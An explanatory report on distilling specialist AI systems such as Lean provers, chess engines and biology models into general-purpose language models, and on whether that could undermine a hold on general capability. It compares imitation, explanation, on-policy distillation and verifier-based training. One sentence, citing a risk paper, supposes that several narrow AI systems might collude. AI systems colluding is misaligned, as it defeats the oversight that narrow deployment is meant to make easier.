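# Distillation of specialist AI outputs back into general-purpose models

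## What specialist systems, general models and distillation are

In machine learning, distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another AI system. The system that produces the outputs is called the teacher, and the model that learns from them is called the student. Companies mostly use distillation to pass the abilities of a large model to a smaller one that costs less to run. This report covers distillation from specialist systems, each good at one kind of work, into general-purpose models, which are meant for every kind of work.

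That flow matters because some proposals for making the arrival of advanced AI safer call for a hold on general capability, under which general-purpose models must not become more capable but narrow systems may. Theorem provers, code checkers and tools for looking inside neural networks would keep improving, and researchers would use them to work on safety. But a theorem prover's output is text, and general-purpose models learn from text. A developer who trains a general model on enough of that output could make it more capable despite the hold.

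### The terms

A specialist system is an AI system built or trained to do well in one field. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes one such system, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean. Lean is a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a proof written as computer code. AlphaProof learned by reinforcement learning, making many attempts and receiving a reward for those that Lean accepted. According to *LAMP* (2026), a paper on a later Lean prover, AlphaProof reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

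A general model works across many fields. It is usually a large language model, a neural network that has learned to predict text by training on a vast amount of it. Anthropic's Claude, for example, can write software, discuss Roman history and draft letters. The border between specialist systems and general models is blurry because a specialist system can have a general model inside it. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026), for instance, presents a theorem-proving system that runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent.

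Developers seldom start from nothing. They first train a base model on broad data and then train it further for particular purposes. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the common pattern, in which one base model gives rise to a mathematics specialist, a programming specialist and a third model that follows instructions well, each far ahead in its own field and far behind in the others. (The paper's own method then fuses such specialists into one model.)

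Training data is the material a model learns from. For *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026), a family of open Lean provers, this was roughly 800,000 items that Lean had verified, sorted into easy, medium and hard. The developers then enlarged the collection about two and a half times by altering existing items, which they checked only lightly instead of verifying each one fully in Lean. The smaller of the two main models solved 86.1% of a standard set of competition problems, with 32 attempts at each. An older prover about 167 times its size solved 82.4%.

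Distillation got its name from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They worked with classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, and noticed that a classifier's wrong answers hold information. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, give a simple case. The label on a photograph says "cat". A teacher model looking at the same photograph may give 72% to cat, 20% to fox, 6% to dog and 2% to rabbit. The label tells a student what the animal is; the teacher's numbers also tell it that this particular cat looks rather like a fox. The classical method trains the student on both, by making the following quantity as small as possible:

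loss = CE(label, student) + λ · KL(teacher ‖ student)

The first term, the cross-entropy, grows when the student gives the correct label a low probability. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the student's probabilities move further from the teacher's. λ sets how much weight the teacher's probabilities get. Hinton and colleagues also flattened the teacher's probabilities so that differences among very unlikely answers became large enough for the student to learn from.

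Their best-known experiment used images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller network trained alone made 146. When the smaller one also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they corrected one number, its built-in bias against answering "3". It had apparently learned to recognise 3s from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network gave to images of other digits, such as certain 2s.

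*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) notes that "distillation" now also covers training on a model's written answers or, where available, its reasoning traces, which are the steps a model writes before its final answer. Some people also use the word when one model only judges another's attempts. A public library of machine-written proofs is distillation material only in the wider sense, because it contains the text of the proofs but not the probabilities behind each step, which stay with whoever runs the prover. We therefore can't assume the digit results apply to it.

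### Which way distillation usually runs

Distillation usually goes from a large, general model to a smaller one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) defines it as training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one, and adds that the leading laboratories routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions for customers. According to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), developers of smaller open models also routinely train on reasoning traces from other companies' frontier models, the most capable of their day. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists two ordinary ways to make a narrow AI: distilling a generalist model and training on limited data for one task.

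Distilling specialists into a general model was also a goal from the start. In the same 2015 paper, Hinton and colleagues took a general image classifier that covered 15,000 categories and made 61 specialists from it, each concentrating on 300 categories that the general model tended to confuse, such as kinds of bridge. Using the specialists alongside the general model raised accuracy from 25.0% to 26.1%. Hinton and colleagues wrote in the paper's last sentence that they had not yet shown that they could distil the specialists' knowledge back into the single large network. Developers now merge specialists into general models, at least when all the models descend from one base model.

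### Why anyone would hold general models and let specialists advance

People who want a pause in AI development fear that general models will become dangerous before anyone knows how to control them. Some AI companies now voice this fear too. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that in June 2026 Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development so that alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, could keep up. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower capability gains and wise use of the extra time, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed. Some critics saw a commercial motive behind the appeal.

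Amodei asked for a slowdown, which is weaker than holding general models at a fixed level. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would stop the creation of more capable general models but allow safe narrow ones. A more selective pause would restrict only the work that makes AI better at building AI.

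*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) gives several reasons to treat narrow systems with less caution than general ones. A narrow system may lack dangerous knowledge that a general one picks up incidentally, and people may find it easier to understand or verify. Acting independently in the world also takes a wide range of skills, which a theorem prover does not have. These are plausible expectations more than findings, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that several narrow systems might collude.

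Supporters of a hold also expect specialists to do useful work in the meantime. Proofs are the clearest case. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) invites mathematicians to work on problems whose solutions would help make AI systems understandable, steerable and cooperative. He describes one result showing that two programs that can read each other's code can each be written to provably cooperate with the other, yet never cooperate with a program that would cheat it. Researchers have already checked proofs of this kind in Lean, using an automated pipeline that writes the proofs for pairs of programs.

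A second hope is verified software, meaning programs formally proved to meet a precise specification. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) suggests applying formal verification to code that AI systems write and to the measures that contain those systems. The guarantee is complete if the stated assumptions hold, but the document acknowledges that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems themselves behave.

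A specialist tool could also explain what happens inside a model, which is the subject of a field called interpretability. Levine points out that even the engineers who design today's models can often follow a model's thinking only by reading the text it writes while reasoning, and newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Reliable explanations of a model's internal activity would give researchers another way to follow its reasoning.

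A specialist system still doesn't replace human judgment. Levine describes an imaginary tool for proving inequalities and lists ways it could disappoint its users. In one, the tool gives a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician meant. Lean would accept the proof, so a person would have to notice the difference.

A more basic difficulty is that the best system in almost any field today is a general one, as Michaud and colleagues observed in 2025. They added that most specialists are general models with extra training. Theorem proving fits this pattern. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes a Lean prover built from scratch with modest computing resources, which solved 50.8% of the standard competition problems in 16 attempts each. The paper acknowledges that the stronger open provers began as large language models. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem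 Proving* (2026) reports that the best general models now write Lean well enough that special training, often necessary a few years ago, matters much less.

Some narrow skills may even require broad training. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial puzzle, deciding whether the number of 1s at sixteen chosen positions in a string is odd or even. Of 40 networks that saw only this puzzle, none had learned it after two billion examples. When the training also included four easier puzzles, each about four of the same positions, 27 of 40 succeeded. Michaud and colleagues call the task contrived and note that self-driving cars do well without a broad education in text. Still, a hold that freezes base models could slow some specialists as well. A general model has little to gain from a specialist that is no better than it is, so the leak of specialist capabilities into general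 models becomes a concern once specialists pull ahead.

### A prover under a hold, and four conditions

Suppose a hold is in force, and one company goes on training a Lean prover, which the rules permit because the prover only does mathematics. After a year, the prover finds proofs that no general model can find, including some that alignment researchers badly want. The company publishes all of them, and a second company, which makes a general model, adds them to its training data.

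For the hold to leak in this way, four things must all be true:

1. The proofs carry skill, and not only answers.
2. They reach the people who train general models.
3. Training on them raises the general ability of those models.
4. No control stops them.

Each of these can fail. Skill, for example, may not transfer if the prover returns only "true" or "false", because a student could memorise the verdicts and be no better at the next theorem. A full proof is more useful because it shows which steps led to the result. But it leaves out the failed attempts, and a proof found by machine search may be a long run of mechanical commands with no method that a student could reuse. Some evidence suggests that skill does transfer when the teacher explains its answers. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), stronger specialists generally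 produced explanations that made stronger students, and in 12 of 27 comparisons the student outperformed the specialist that had taught it. However, those specialists wrote out their reasons in words, which a bare Lean proof does not include.

How widely the work spreads depends on how the first company releases it. The company could give the proofs to a few research groups, or publish only the list of theorems that Lean has confirmed. In the example, it posts everything on the open web, where any developer can easily collect it.

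The third condition fails if the general model can already do what the proofs would teach, or if it learns little from them beyond Lean's notation. To control this transfer, a licence could forbid training on the proofs, the second company could filter them out, or inspectors could examine what went into a training run. These controls work only if someone can tell where the data came from.

The conditions also affect one another. A proof with clear steps and a readable explanation is more useful to an alignment researcher than a verdict alone, and it is probably better training material too.

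### Two meanings of "raises general capability"

The third condition is ambiguous because general capability can rise in two senses. If the second company's model gets much better at writing Lean after training on the proofs but is otherwise unchanged, its general capability has risen in the sense that a broad model now has one more strong field. It rises in a stronger sense if the model also gets better at subjects that appear nowhere in the proofs, such as diagnosing faults in machinery or reading contracts. This requires transfer, a gain in one field that results from training in another. To tell the two apart, a developer has to test the model on fields the new data doesn't cover, both before and after training.

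In the digit experiment, the student learned about the missing 3s because the teacher's probabilities contained information about them. The result therefore doesn't show that transfer between unrelated subjects is easy. A theorem prover's outputs contain no information about contracts. If training on its proofs made a general model better at reading contracts, the improvement would have to come from something the model learned from the proofs, perhaps a habit of checking each step before taking the next.

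A hold must specify which sense applies. If it forbids any gain in a general model, an improvement in Lean alone is a breach. If it limits overall ability, improvement in one field may be tolerable, depending on the field. But developers of general models could also add the output of a code verifier, then a chemistry system, then a tool for planning experiments, and end up with a much more capable model even if no gain in one field transferred to another. A rule based on an average score across many fields could be slow to catch this, because each addition would raise the average only a little.

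## Four ways a specialist can teach another model

A developer can pass a specialist's skill to a general model by copying the specialist's answers, copying its reasoning, using its probabilities, or having it grade the general model's own attempts. These methods need different kinds of access to the specialist and fail in different ways. Chess is useful for comparing them because the best chess programs produce no language. Stockfish, an open-source engine that plays far better than any human, takes a position and returns a move, a numerical evaluation and the line of play it expects from both sides.

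### Imitating final answers

The simplest channel needs only a file of problems and answers. The developer runs the specialist on many problems, stores the results and trains the student to reproduce them. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Training makes the following quantity, the cross-entropy loss, as small as possible:

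L = −(1/n) · Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the problem, y is the specialist's answer, n is the answer's length in tokens, and π is the probability that the student gives to the answer's next token after reading the problem and the earlier tokens. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, A, B and C, and the student gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. If the next token in the specialist's answer is A, it adds −log 0.4, or 0.92, to the sum. If the student had given A a probability of 0.8, it would add only 0.22. The formula doesn't use the probabilities that the specialist gave to B and C.

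Answers alone can teach a model a lot when there are enough of them. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Ethan Tang (2026) trained KinGPT, a very small language model with 25 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), on only chess positions and best moves. One version, trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions, found a correct move in 81.7% of positions from checkmate puzzles that were not in its training data. Another version, trained on 54,681 positions from games that Stockfish played against weaker versions of itself, found a correct move in 2.2% of positions, and only 28.3% of its answers were legal moves. Tang attributes the gap mainly to the kind of position in each training set, but the first set was also about 240 times larger, so the experiment can't separate the two causes.

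The same method works on models that started out as general ones. Tang describes an earlier system, ChessLLM, a language model with three billion parameters trained on Stockfish's best moves. It reached 1530 on the Elo scale of playing strength against weakened versions of Stockfish, with up to ten tries at each move.

Imitation has a known weakness with long answers. The student trains only on text that the specialist wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REGEN*, explain that once the student's text drifts away from the training data, its errors can grow rapidly. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares imitation to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose excellent moves come in positions that a novice will rarely reach. A proof of several hundred lines leaves much more room for drift than a one-move chess puzzle.

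### Imitating explanations

Developers can apply the same loss to longer text. If the specialist is a language model, they store its reasoning traces and train the student to reproduce both the traces and the answers. Stockfish doesn't produce traces, so something else has to put its computation into words.

In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a second AI model for this. For each puzzle, Stockfish computed the best move and the line of play that follows. Gemini 3 Flash, a general model from Google, then received the position, Stockfish's solution and hints such as the opponent's last move and the tactic involved. Gemini had to write four to ten sentences of analysis that reached the right move as if it did not know the answer, without mentioning an engine. Tang and colleagues call this feigned discovery prompting.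 They reasoned that an explanation written openly from a known answer would teach a student model how to justify moves but not how to find them.

The student, C1, began as Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open four-billion-parameter model that solved almost none of the test puzzles. It trained on about 40,000 of these explanations, chosen so that rare tactics appeared often enough, and never saw the hints. A second stage used reinforcement learning on about 40,000 different puzzles and rewarded C1 only when its final answer was Stockfish's move.

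The test had 900 puzzles and scored only the first move. C1 reached 40.9% after imitation and 48.1% after reinforcement learning. The best open model in the comparison, DeepSeek Chat V3.1, scored 20.0%, while the strongest commercial models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored 76.7% and 75.4%. However, C1 used an average of 178 tokens per answer, compared with 12,193 for GPT-5.

C1 beat Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 40.8% and had written the explanations C1 learned from. The moves in those explanations came from Stockfish, which solves most such puzzles and remained far ahead of C1. Tang and colleagues present the result as a student surpassing its teacher, but that describes only C1's lead over Gemini.

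None of the training sets that Tang and colleagues compared consisted of moves alone, so their results don't directly show how much the explanations added. They did vary how the explanations were written, using about 8,000 examples each time. Accuracy was 20.1% with the full method, 17.3% without the hints about tactics, and 16.3% when Gemini no longer had to pretend it was discovering the move. Adding examples made a bigger difference, raising the full method's accuracy to 29.7% at 16,000 examples and 40.9% at 39,000.

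Ethan Tang's May 2026 paper was partly a reply to this work. He compared C1 with a version of KinGPT trained on both of his sets of positions. On the 20 types of puzzle used to test C1, KinGPT found the right first move 70.3% of the time and C1 53.6%. KinGPT is about 160 times smaller than C1 and writes no explanations. Tang concluded that pattern-matching largely explains the high scores of chess-trained language models.

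The comparison is uneven because the two models were tested on different samples of puzzles, and KinGPT trained on 13.4 million positions, against roughly 80,000 puzzles for C1. It still shows that a model can score well on these puzzles without any explanations. A model might learn more per example from explanations, but neither paper tested this.

Tang also objected that C1's reward depended only on the final move, so training could reinforce a faulty explanation that happened to end in a good move. He cited work by Valmeekam and colleagues in which models did as well or better when incoherent text replaced their reasoning traces.

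Later results support his doubts about C1. In October 2026, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen reported in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* that C1 lost all 32 full games it played against chess engines. On 1,000 ordinary positions from human games, it avoided a serious mistake only 38.8% of the time. A student can therefore do well on the kind of problem its teacher supplied and still be poor at the wider skill.

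Fesser, Zhang and colleagues found a similar narrowing in biology in *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026). They connected language models to existing models of DNA, RNA and proteins and trained them on written reasoning. In one task, the model had to work out how a genetic variant leads to a disease. Accuracy on familiar biological pathways rose from about 68% after one pass through the training data to about 90% after 16. On unfamiliar pathways, it peaked at around 73% after two to four passes and was back to 68% after 32. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on unfamiliar pathways by about five percentage points when applied to a model whose training on written reasoning had stopped earlier.

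### Building the specialist into the language model

Bhaskar and colleagues wanted a model that could both play chess well and explain its moves. They built a chess engine into a language model instead of training the language model only on an engine's output. Their system, QUEEN, contains Leela, a neural network that plays chess at a nearly superhuman level, and SmolLM3, a general language model with three billion parameters. New layers between the two let the language model read Leela's internal activations, the numbers Leela computes while choosing a move.

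At first the language model could not use anything from these layers, so Bhaskar and colleagues trained them on simple questions with answers a program could check, such as which piece stands on a given square or which captures would be possible after a certain sequence of moves. The model then learned to write explanations from examples that GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model from OpenAI, had written for 15,000 positions.

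QUEEN then went through seven rounds of self-improvement. In each round, it picked three promising moves in a position and explained the positions they led to. A separate language model merged these explanations into one for the original position. Bhaskar and colleagues discarded the merged explanation if Stockfish judged its line of play worse than the original line, and trained QUEEN on the rest. QUEEN's rating rose from 1782 to 2697. Under the same conditions, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201. The median grandmaster is rated 2730 in fast games on the chess site Lichess.

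Two further experiments suggest that the written explanations were not the main source of QUEEN's skill. In one, Bhaskar and colleagues replaced Leela with a written list of the pieces and kept the rest of the early training. The language model then avoided a mistake on the first move in only 9.7% of tactical puzzles, down from 73.9%. In the other, they replaced GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations with template sentences based on Stockfish's older, hand-written rules for judging positions. The resulting model was stronger at each of the four stages they compared, scoring 2497 against 2346 at the last.

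QUEEN explains chess less well than it plays. It scored 2.76 out of 5 for using chess concepts correctly, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.61. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the judge and may have favoured its own style, but Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that errors in QUEEN's explanations can persist from one round to the next.

This approach requires the specialist's weights, meaning the full set of its parameters. Someone who has only Leela's published moves could not build QUEEN.

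### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer, and the teacher then computes how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. Training brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. It does so by reducing the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over all positions in the student's answers:

KL(student ‖ teacher) = Σₐ S(a) · log( S(a) / T(a) )

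S(a) and T(a) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token a, and the sum runs over every possible next token. Take the student from before, with 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 for A, B and C, and a teacher that gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1:

0.4 · ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.1) = −0.277 + 0.805 + 0 ≈ 0.53 nats

(A nat is the unit you get when you use natural logarithms.) Most of the divergence comes from B, to which the student assigns a much higher probability than the teacher does.

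The formula is called "reverse" because the classical method puts the teacher first, which would give 0.39 nats here. *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) explains that the classical order penalises a student for giving low probability to anything the teacher might plausibly write. The reverse order penalises it for writing text to which the teacher gives low probability, so the student tends to settle on a few of the teacher's most likely continuations.

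Some versions score only the token that the student wrote, using log(T/S). In the example, A would score +0.69, B −1.61 and C 0. Training is efficient because the student gets feedback on every token, rather than one right-or-wrong verdict per answer. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab reproduced the recipe behind the Qwen3 models with a fraction of the computation that reinforcement learning needed.

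Chen and colleagues compared on-policy distillation with plain imitation. They trained specialists in mathematics, programming and following instructions from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, then used all three to teach a fresh copy of that model, a multi-teacher method that some developers use at industrial scale. On a test of following instructions, imitation scored 65.4% and on-policy distillation scored 73.2%. On a programming test, they scored 57.3% and 62.2%. Their scores on school mathematics hardly differed, at 79.4% and 79.9%. The on-policy method also included a reward for correct answers, so the gains may not all come from the teacher's probabilities.

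On-policy distillation requires much closer access to the teacher. The teacher has to give probabilities for text the student has just written, so they can't be computed and stored in advance. The full formula needs a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position, though *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) describes a shortcut that uses only the 16 tokens to which the student assigns the highest probability.

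The teacher and student must also split text into tokens in the same way. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that the comparison is otherwise meaningless, and that even two models with the same tokens can have token sequences that don't line up if they mark conversation turns differently. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that a mismatch can penalise correct answers.

These requirements rule out Stockfish, which gives no probabilities for words. Leela gives a probability for each legal move, so a developer could apply the formula to the choice of move but not to the explanation. A Lean prover built on the same base model as the general model would fit much better.

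On-policy distillation can go wrong even with a suitable teacher:

- The student may already have made a mistake. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) finds that the teacher's probabilities then split between correcting the error and carrying on with it, and reverse KL mostly teaches the student to carry on.
- The student may never try what the teacher prefers. If it gives A a probability of one in ten thousand, it will almost never write A, and so it gets almost no chance to learn that A was right. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) identifies this as a loss of some of the most informative lessons.
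- The teacher may be unsure. In a small simulation in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026), the training signal became unstable when the teacher spread its probability over many options.
- Answers may become long and repetitive in style. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a comparison on mathematics in which reverse KL scored 2.45 points higher than the classical order on average, but with a limit of 4,096 tokens the student's answers grew much longer and less varied.

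A developer may not need to run the teacher while training the student. Chen and colleagues had saved about 800,000 attempts, including failures, that their three specialists made during training. They stored each attempt with its reward and the probability the specialist gave it at the time. They then selected 140,000 attempts, half of them successful, and used them to train a student by reinforcement learning. The student scored 58.4% on a test of harder mathematics, compared with 57.3% for on-policy distillation. Both methods scored 62.2% on the programming test, and the new student did slightly worse at following instructions, with 71.5% against 73.2%. Training was about five times as fast, and the method doesn't require the teacher and student to use the same tokens.

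The experiments used small models and standard tests. If the result holds for stronger specialists, a company that keeps its prover private but shares the prover's training logs could be giving away much of what the prover can teach.

### Using the specialist as a verifier

The specialist can also grade the student's answers instead of supplying its own. The developer provides a set of problems, the student writes several answers to each, and the specialist scores them. Training then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. When the specialist can check answers exactly, as Lean can check a proof, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

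A widely used version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It compares each answer with the others to the same problem. If the student writes G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁ … r_G)) / std(r₁ … r_G)

Suppose a verifier grades four answers 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, which makes the advantages +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then raises the probability of every token in the first and last answers and lowers it in the other two. The student adjusts its parameters to increase this average over all answers and tokens:

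J = average of min( ρ · Aᵢ , clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ ) − β · KL(student ‖ reference)

For each token, ρ is its probability under the updated student divided by its probability under the version that wrote the answer. Clipping removes any benefit from pushing ρ further than ε from 1 in the favoured direction, which limits how much one batch of answers can change the student. The last term, weighted by β, keeps the student close to a reference model, usually the one it started from.

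If all four answers are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. This is why C1 was first trained to imitate explanations. Tang and colleagues report that earlier researchers had little success with reinforcement learning on chess, which they attribute to starting models that almost never found the right move. After the imitation step, reinforcement learning added 7.2 points.

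The reward also has to match the goal closely. When Tang and colleagues gave half credit for a move that began or ended on the correct square, C1's accuracy dropped to 39.3%, below its level before reinforcement learning. Even an exact check on the final answer can reward bad reasoning. *DC-W2S* (2026), a paper on reasoning in biology, warns that a model can reach a correct answer through faulty steps, which could lead researchers to do expensive laboratory work on a false lead.

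Biology rarely allows exact checks, because the only sure test is usually an experiment. Istrate, Milletari and colleagues replaced the experiment with a model's prediction in *rbio1*, a 2025 workshop paper from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative. They asked the student, a three-billion-parameter language model called Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, whether suppressing one gene in a certain type of cell would change the activity of another. The verifier was a small neural network with no language training. It was trained on laboratory results from three types of cell and made predictions for a fourth. The student received a reward between 0 and 1, based on the probability the network assigned to its answer.

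Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on gene pairs with a real effect and on pairs without one, so guessing gives 0.5. The original language model scored 0.522. Training with the network as verifier raised its score to 0.855, close to the 0.883 of a student that learned directly from laboratory results. SUMMER, the best earlier method, scored 0.799. The student found 80.7% of the real effects and SUMMER found 62.6%, although SUMMER produced fewer false alarms. Adding a one-sentence request for step-by-step reasoning to the prompt raised the student's score to 0.889.

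So a specialist that cannot use language can teach a language model just by grading its answers. But Istrate and colleagues did not include the network's own score among their baselines, so it is unclear how much of the network's skill the student absorbed. The network had also learned from real experiments, so the training still depended indirectly on laboratory data. Training was slow as well, taking about ten days on eight high-end graphics processors with a single verifier.

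*Reasoning with cells*, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's announcement of the same project, also describes a larger teacher, TranscriptFormer, which models many kinds of cell across species. The student learned from TranscriptFormer which genes tend to be active together, and this also improved its answers about suppressing genes, a small case of transfer between related tasks. The announcement gives no figure for the improvement.

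A verifier that only predicts will sometimes be wrong, and the student will learn its mistakes. Grading by probability is meant to limit the damage, since a doubtful prediction produces a weaker reward. However, GRPO can cancel this out. Suppose the network gives "yes" a probability of 0.51, and the student's four answers are yes, no, no and yes. The rewards are 0.51, 0.49, 0.49 and 0.51. Their mean is 0.50 and their standard deviation 0.01, so the advantages are again +1, −1, −1 and +1. A near coin-toss moves the student as strongly as a certainty would. (In rbio1, answers also earned rewards for their format and for mentioning the genes, so the doubt cancels completely only if all four earn the same amount for those.)

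A general model can also use a verifier without learning from it. Ethan Tang gave an older language model up to ten attempts at each position in his checkmate puzzles. It found a correct move in 2.0% of positions on its own and 21.2% when a program rejected illegal and unhelpful moves and listed alternatives. Some of the gain comes simply from ruling out wrong moves, and all of it disappears when the program is disconnected. A hold that covers only training would not affect this kind of help.

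### The access each channel needs

A verifier doesn't always have to run during training. C1's reward only compared its move with Stockfish's, so a stored list of best moves was enough. Stored answers would also work for yes-or-no questions like those in rbio1. But a student can write a proof that nobody has seen before, so a running verifier has to check it.

| Method | Least access to the specialist that is enough | Example with a specialist that uses no language |
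|---|---|---|
| Imitating final answers | Stored files of problems and answers | KinGPT, trained on positions and best moves |
| Imitating explanations | Stored reasoning traces, or stored solutions that another model can explain | C1, trained on explanations of Stockfish's moves |
| On-policy distillation | Token probabilities from a running system that uses the same tokens as the student | None of the chess or biology systems |
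| Using the specialist as a verifier | A running system, or stored answers if each question has one right answer | rbio1, graded by a small biological network |
| Learning from training logs | Stored attempts with their rewards and probabilities | None; the teachers were language models |
| Building the specialist into the student | The specialist's weights | QUEEN, which contains Leela |

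## How developers already merge specialists into general models

A company that owns both a specialist and a general model has every kind of access in the table above. In 2025 and 2026, several AI companies used that access to build their main general models. They made copies of one model and trained each copy intensively in a single field, mainly so that these specialists could then teach one general model.

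### DeepSeek-V3.2

The Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) describes the process in its report on DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek used large-scale reinforcement learning to train six specialists from the same base model, one each for mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general work with tools, software engineering with tools, and search. The same system also covered writing and general question answering.

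DeepSeek then used the specialists to generate training data, with different models producing the examples that contained long reasoning traces and those that contained only direct answers. It trained the general model on the examples from all the fields.

Finally, DeepSeek trained the model on reasoning, tool use and general conversation together, over thousands of steps of reinforcement learning. It used automatic rules to reward the reasoning and tool tasks, and another model to score general answers against criteria specific to each prompt. DeepSeek combined the tasks in one stage because a model trained on one field after another tends to forget the earlier ones.

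According to DeepSeek, models trained on the specialists' data performed only slightly below the specialists, and the later mixed reinforcement learning stage effectively closed the gap. The company gives no figures for this. The first result matters more here, because the later stage gave the model further practice with rewards and didn't depend on the specialists. If DeepSeek is right, training on written text alone transferred nearly all of the specialists' skill. An experimental variant, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, also used the dataset and reward method of DeepSeekMath-V2, a model for mathematical proofs.

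### The move to on-policy distillation

DeepSeek changed the last step for its next major model, DeepSeek-V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters. It still trained specialists by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it replaced the whole mixed stage with on-policy distillation, using more than ten of the specialists as teachers (DeepSeek, 2026). Developers call this multi-teacher on-policy distillation.

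DeepSeek compares the student's and the teacher's probabilities for all of the more than 100,000 possible next tokens. Scoring only the token the student wrote uses fewer resources, but DeepSeek found that it gives noisy feedback and often makes training unstable. Storing all those probabilities for every teacher would take far too much space, so DeepSeek's system saves the teacher's last internal state at each position, which is much smaller, and rebuilds the probabilities from it as needed during training. This requires part of the teacher's weights, so it suits a company that owns the teacher.

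Other developers have adopted multi-teacher distillation. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a South Korean model that learned from twelve specialists. Three cover reasoning in mathematics, science and code. Five use tools for tasks such as writing software or handling office files, and four teach behaviour such as following instructions or declining to answer when unsure.

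Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with seven specialists. Six were trained with reinforcement learning, and the seventh, for software engineering, was trained to imitate solutions that had passed the relevant tests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a model with two specialists, one for reasoning and tool use and one for conversation, helpfulness and safety.

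| General model | Total parameters | Specialists | What the specialists supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671 billion | Six main fields | Written answers and reasoning traces |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | More than ten | Probabilities for every possible next token |
| Solar Open 2 | 250 billion | Twelve | Probabilities for every possible next token |
| Motif 3 | 314 billion | Seven | The probability of each token the student wrote |
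| Beam | 501 billion | Two | Written traces, then probabilities for every possible next token |

### Choosing a teacher for each prompt

A developer with several teachers has to decide which one scores each answer. Upstage sends each prompt to exactly one specialist, so a mathematics problem goes to the mathematics specialist. The computation needed for scoring therefore depends on the number of answers, not the number of specialists. Each of the twelve specialists is as large as Solar Open 2, so the system loads them into the processors' memory in turn and groups answers by teacher to avoid constant swapping.

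Reflection AI chooses the teacher according to the task, and for some tasks it chooses at random. Mathematics and code always go to the reasoning specialist, and safety always goes to the conversational one. Instruction-following tasks are equally likely to go to either. For some tool-use tasks, the reasoning specialist supplies 60% of the answers, because those tasks need both planning and attention to what the user wants.

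More elaborate routing may not help. In *Beyond Teacher Assignment*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared routing by field with averaging all the teachers' probabilities and with picking a teacher based on the student's answer. At three model sizes, neither alternative changed the average score by more than 0.7 points.

### Why developers train specialists separately

Motif Technologies grouped the 13 kinds of verifier its tasks needed into six separate training runs, although training one model on all fields at once would have been simpler. The verifiers differ greatly in speed and reliability. Software can often check a mathematics answer directly, but a task in a computer terminal may take the model 100 turns and an hour before the verifier can mark it right or wrong. For office documents, another AI model has to compare the result with a reference document. Motif Technologies argues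 that mixing such different rewards would let a problem in one field disturb training in the others.

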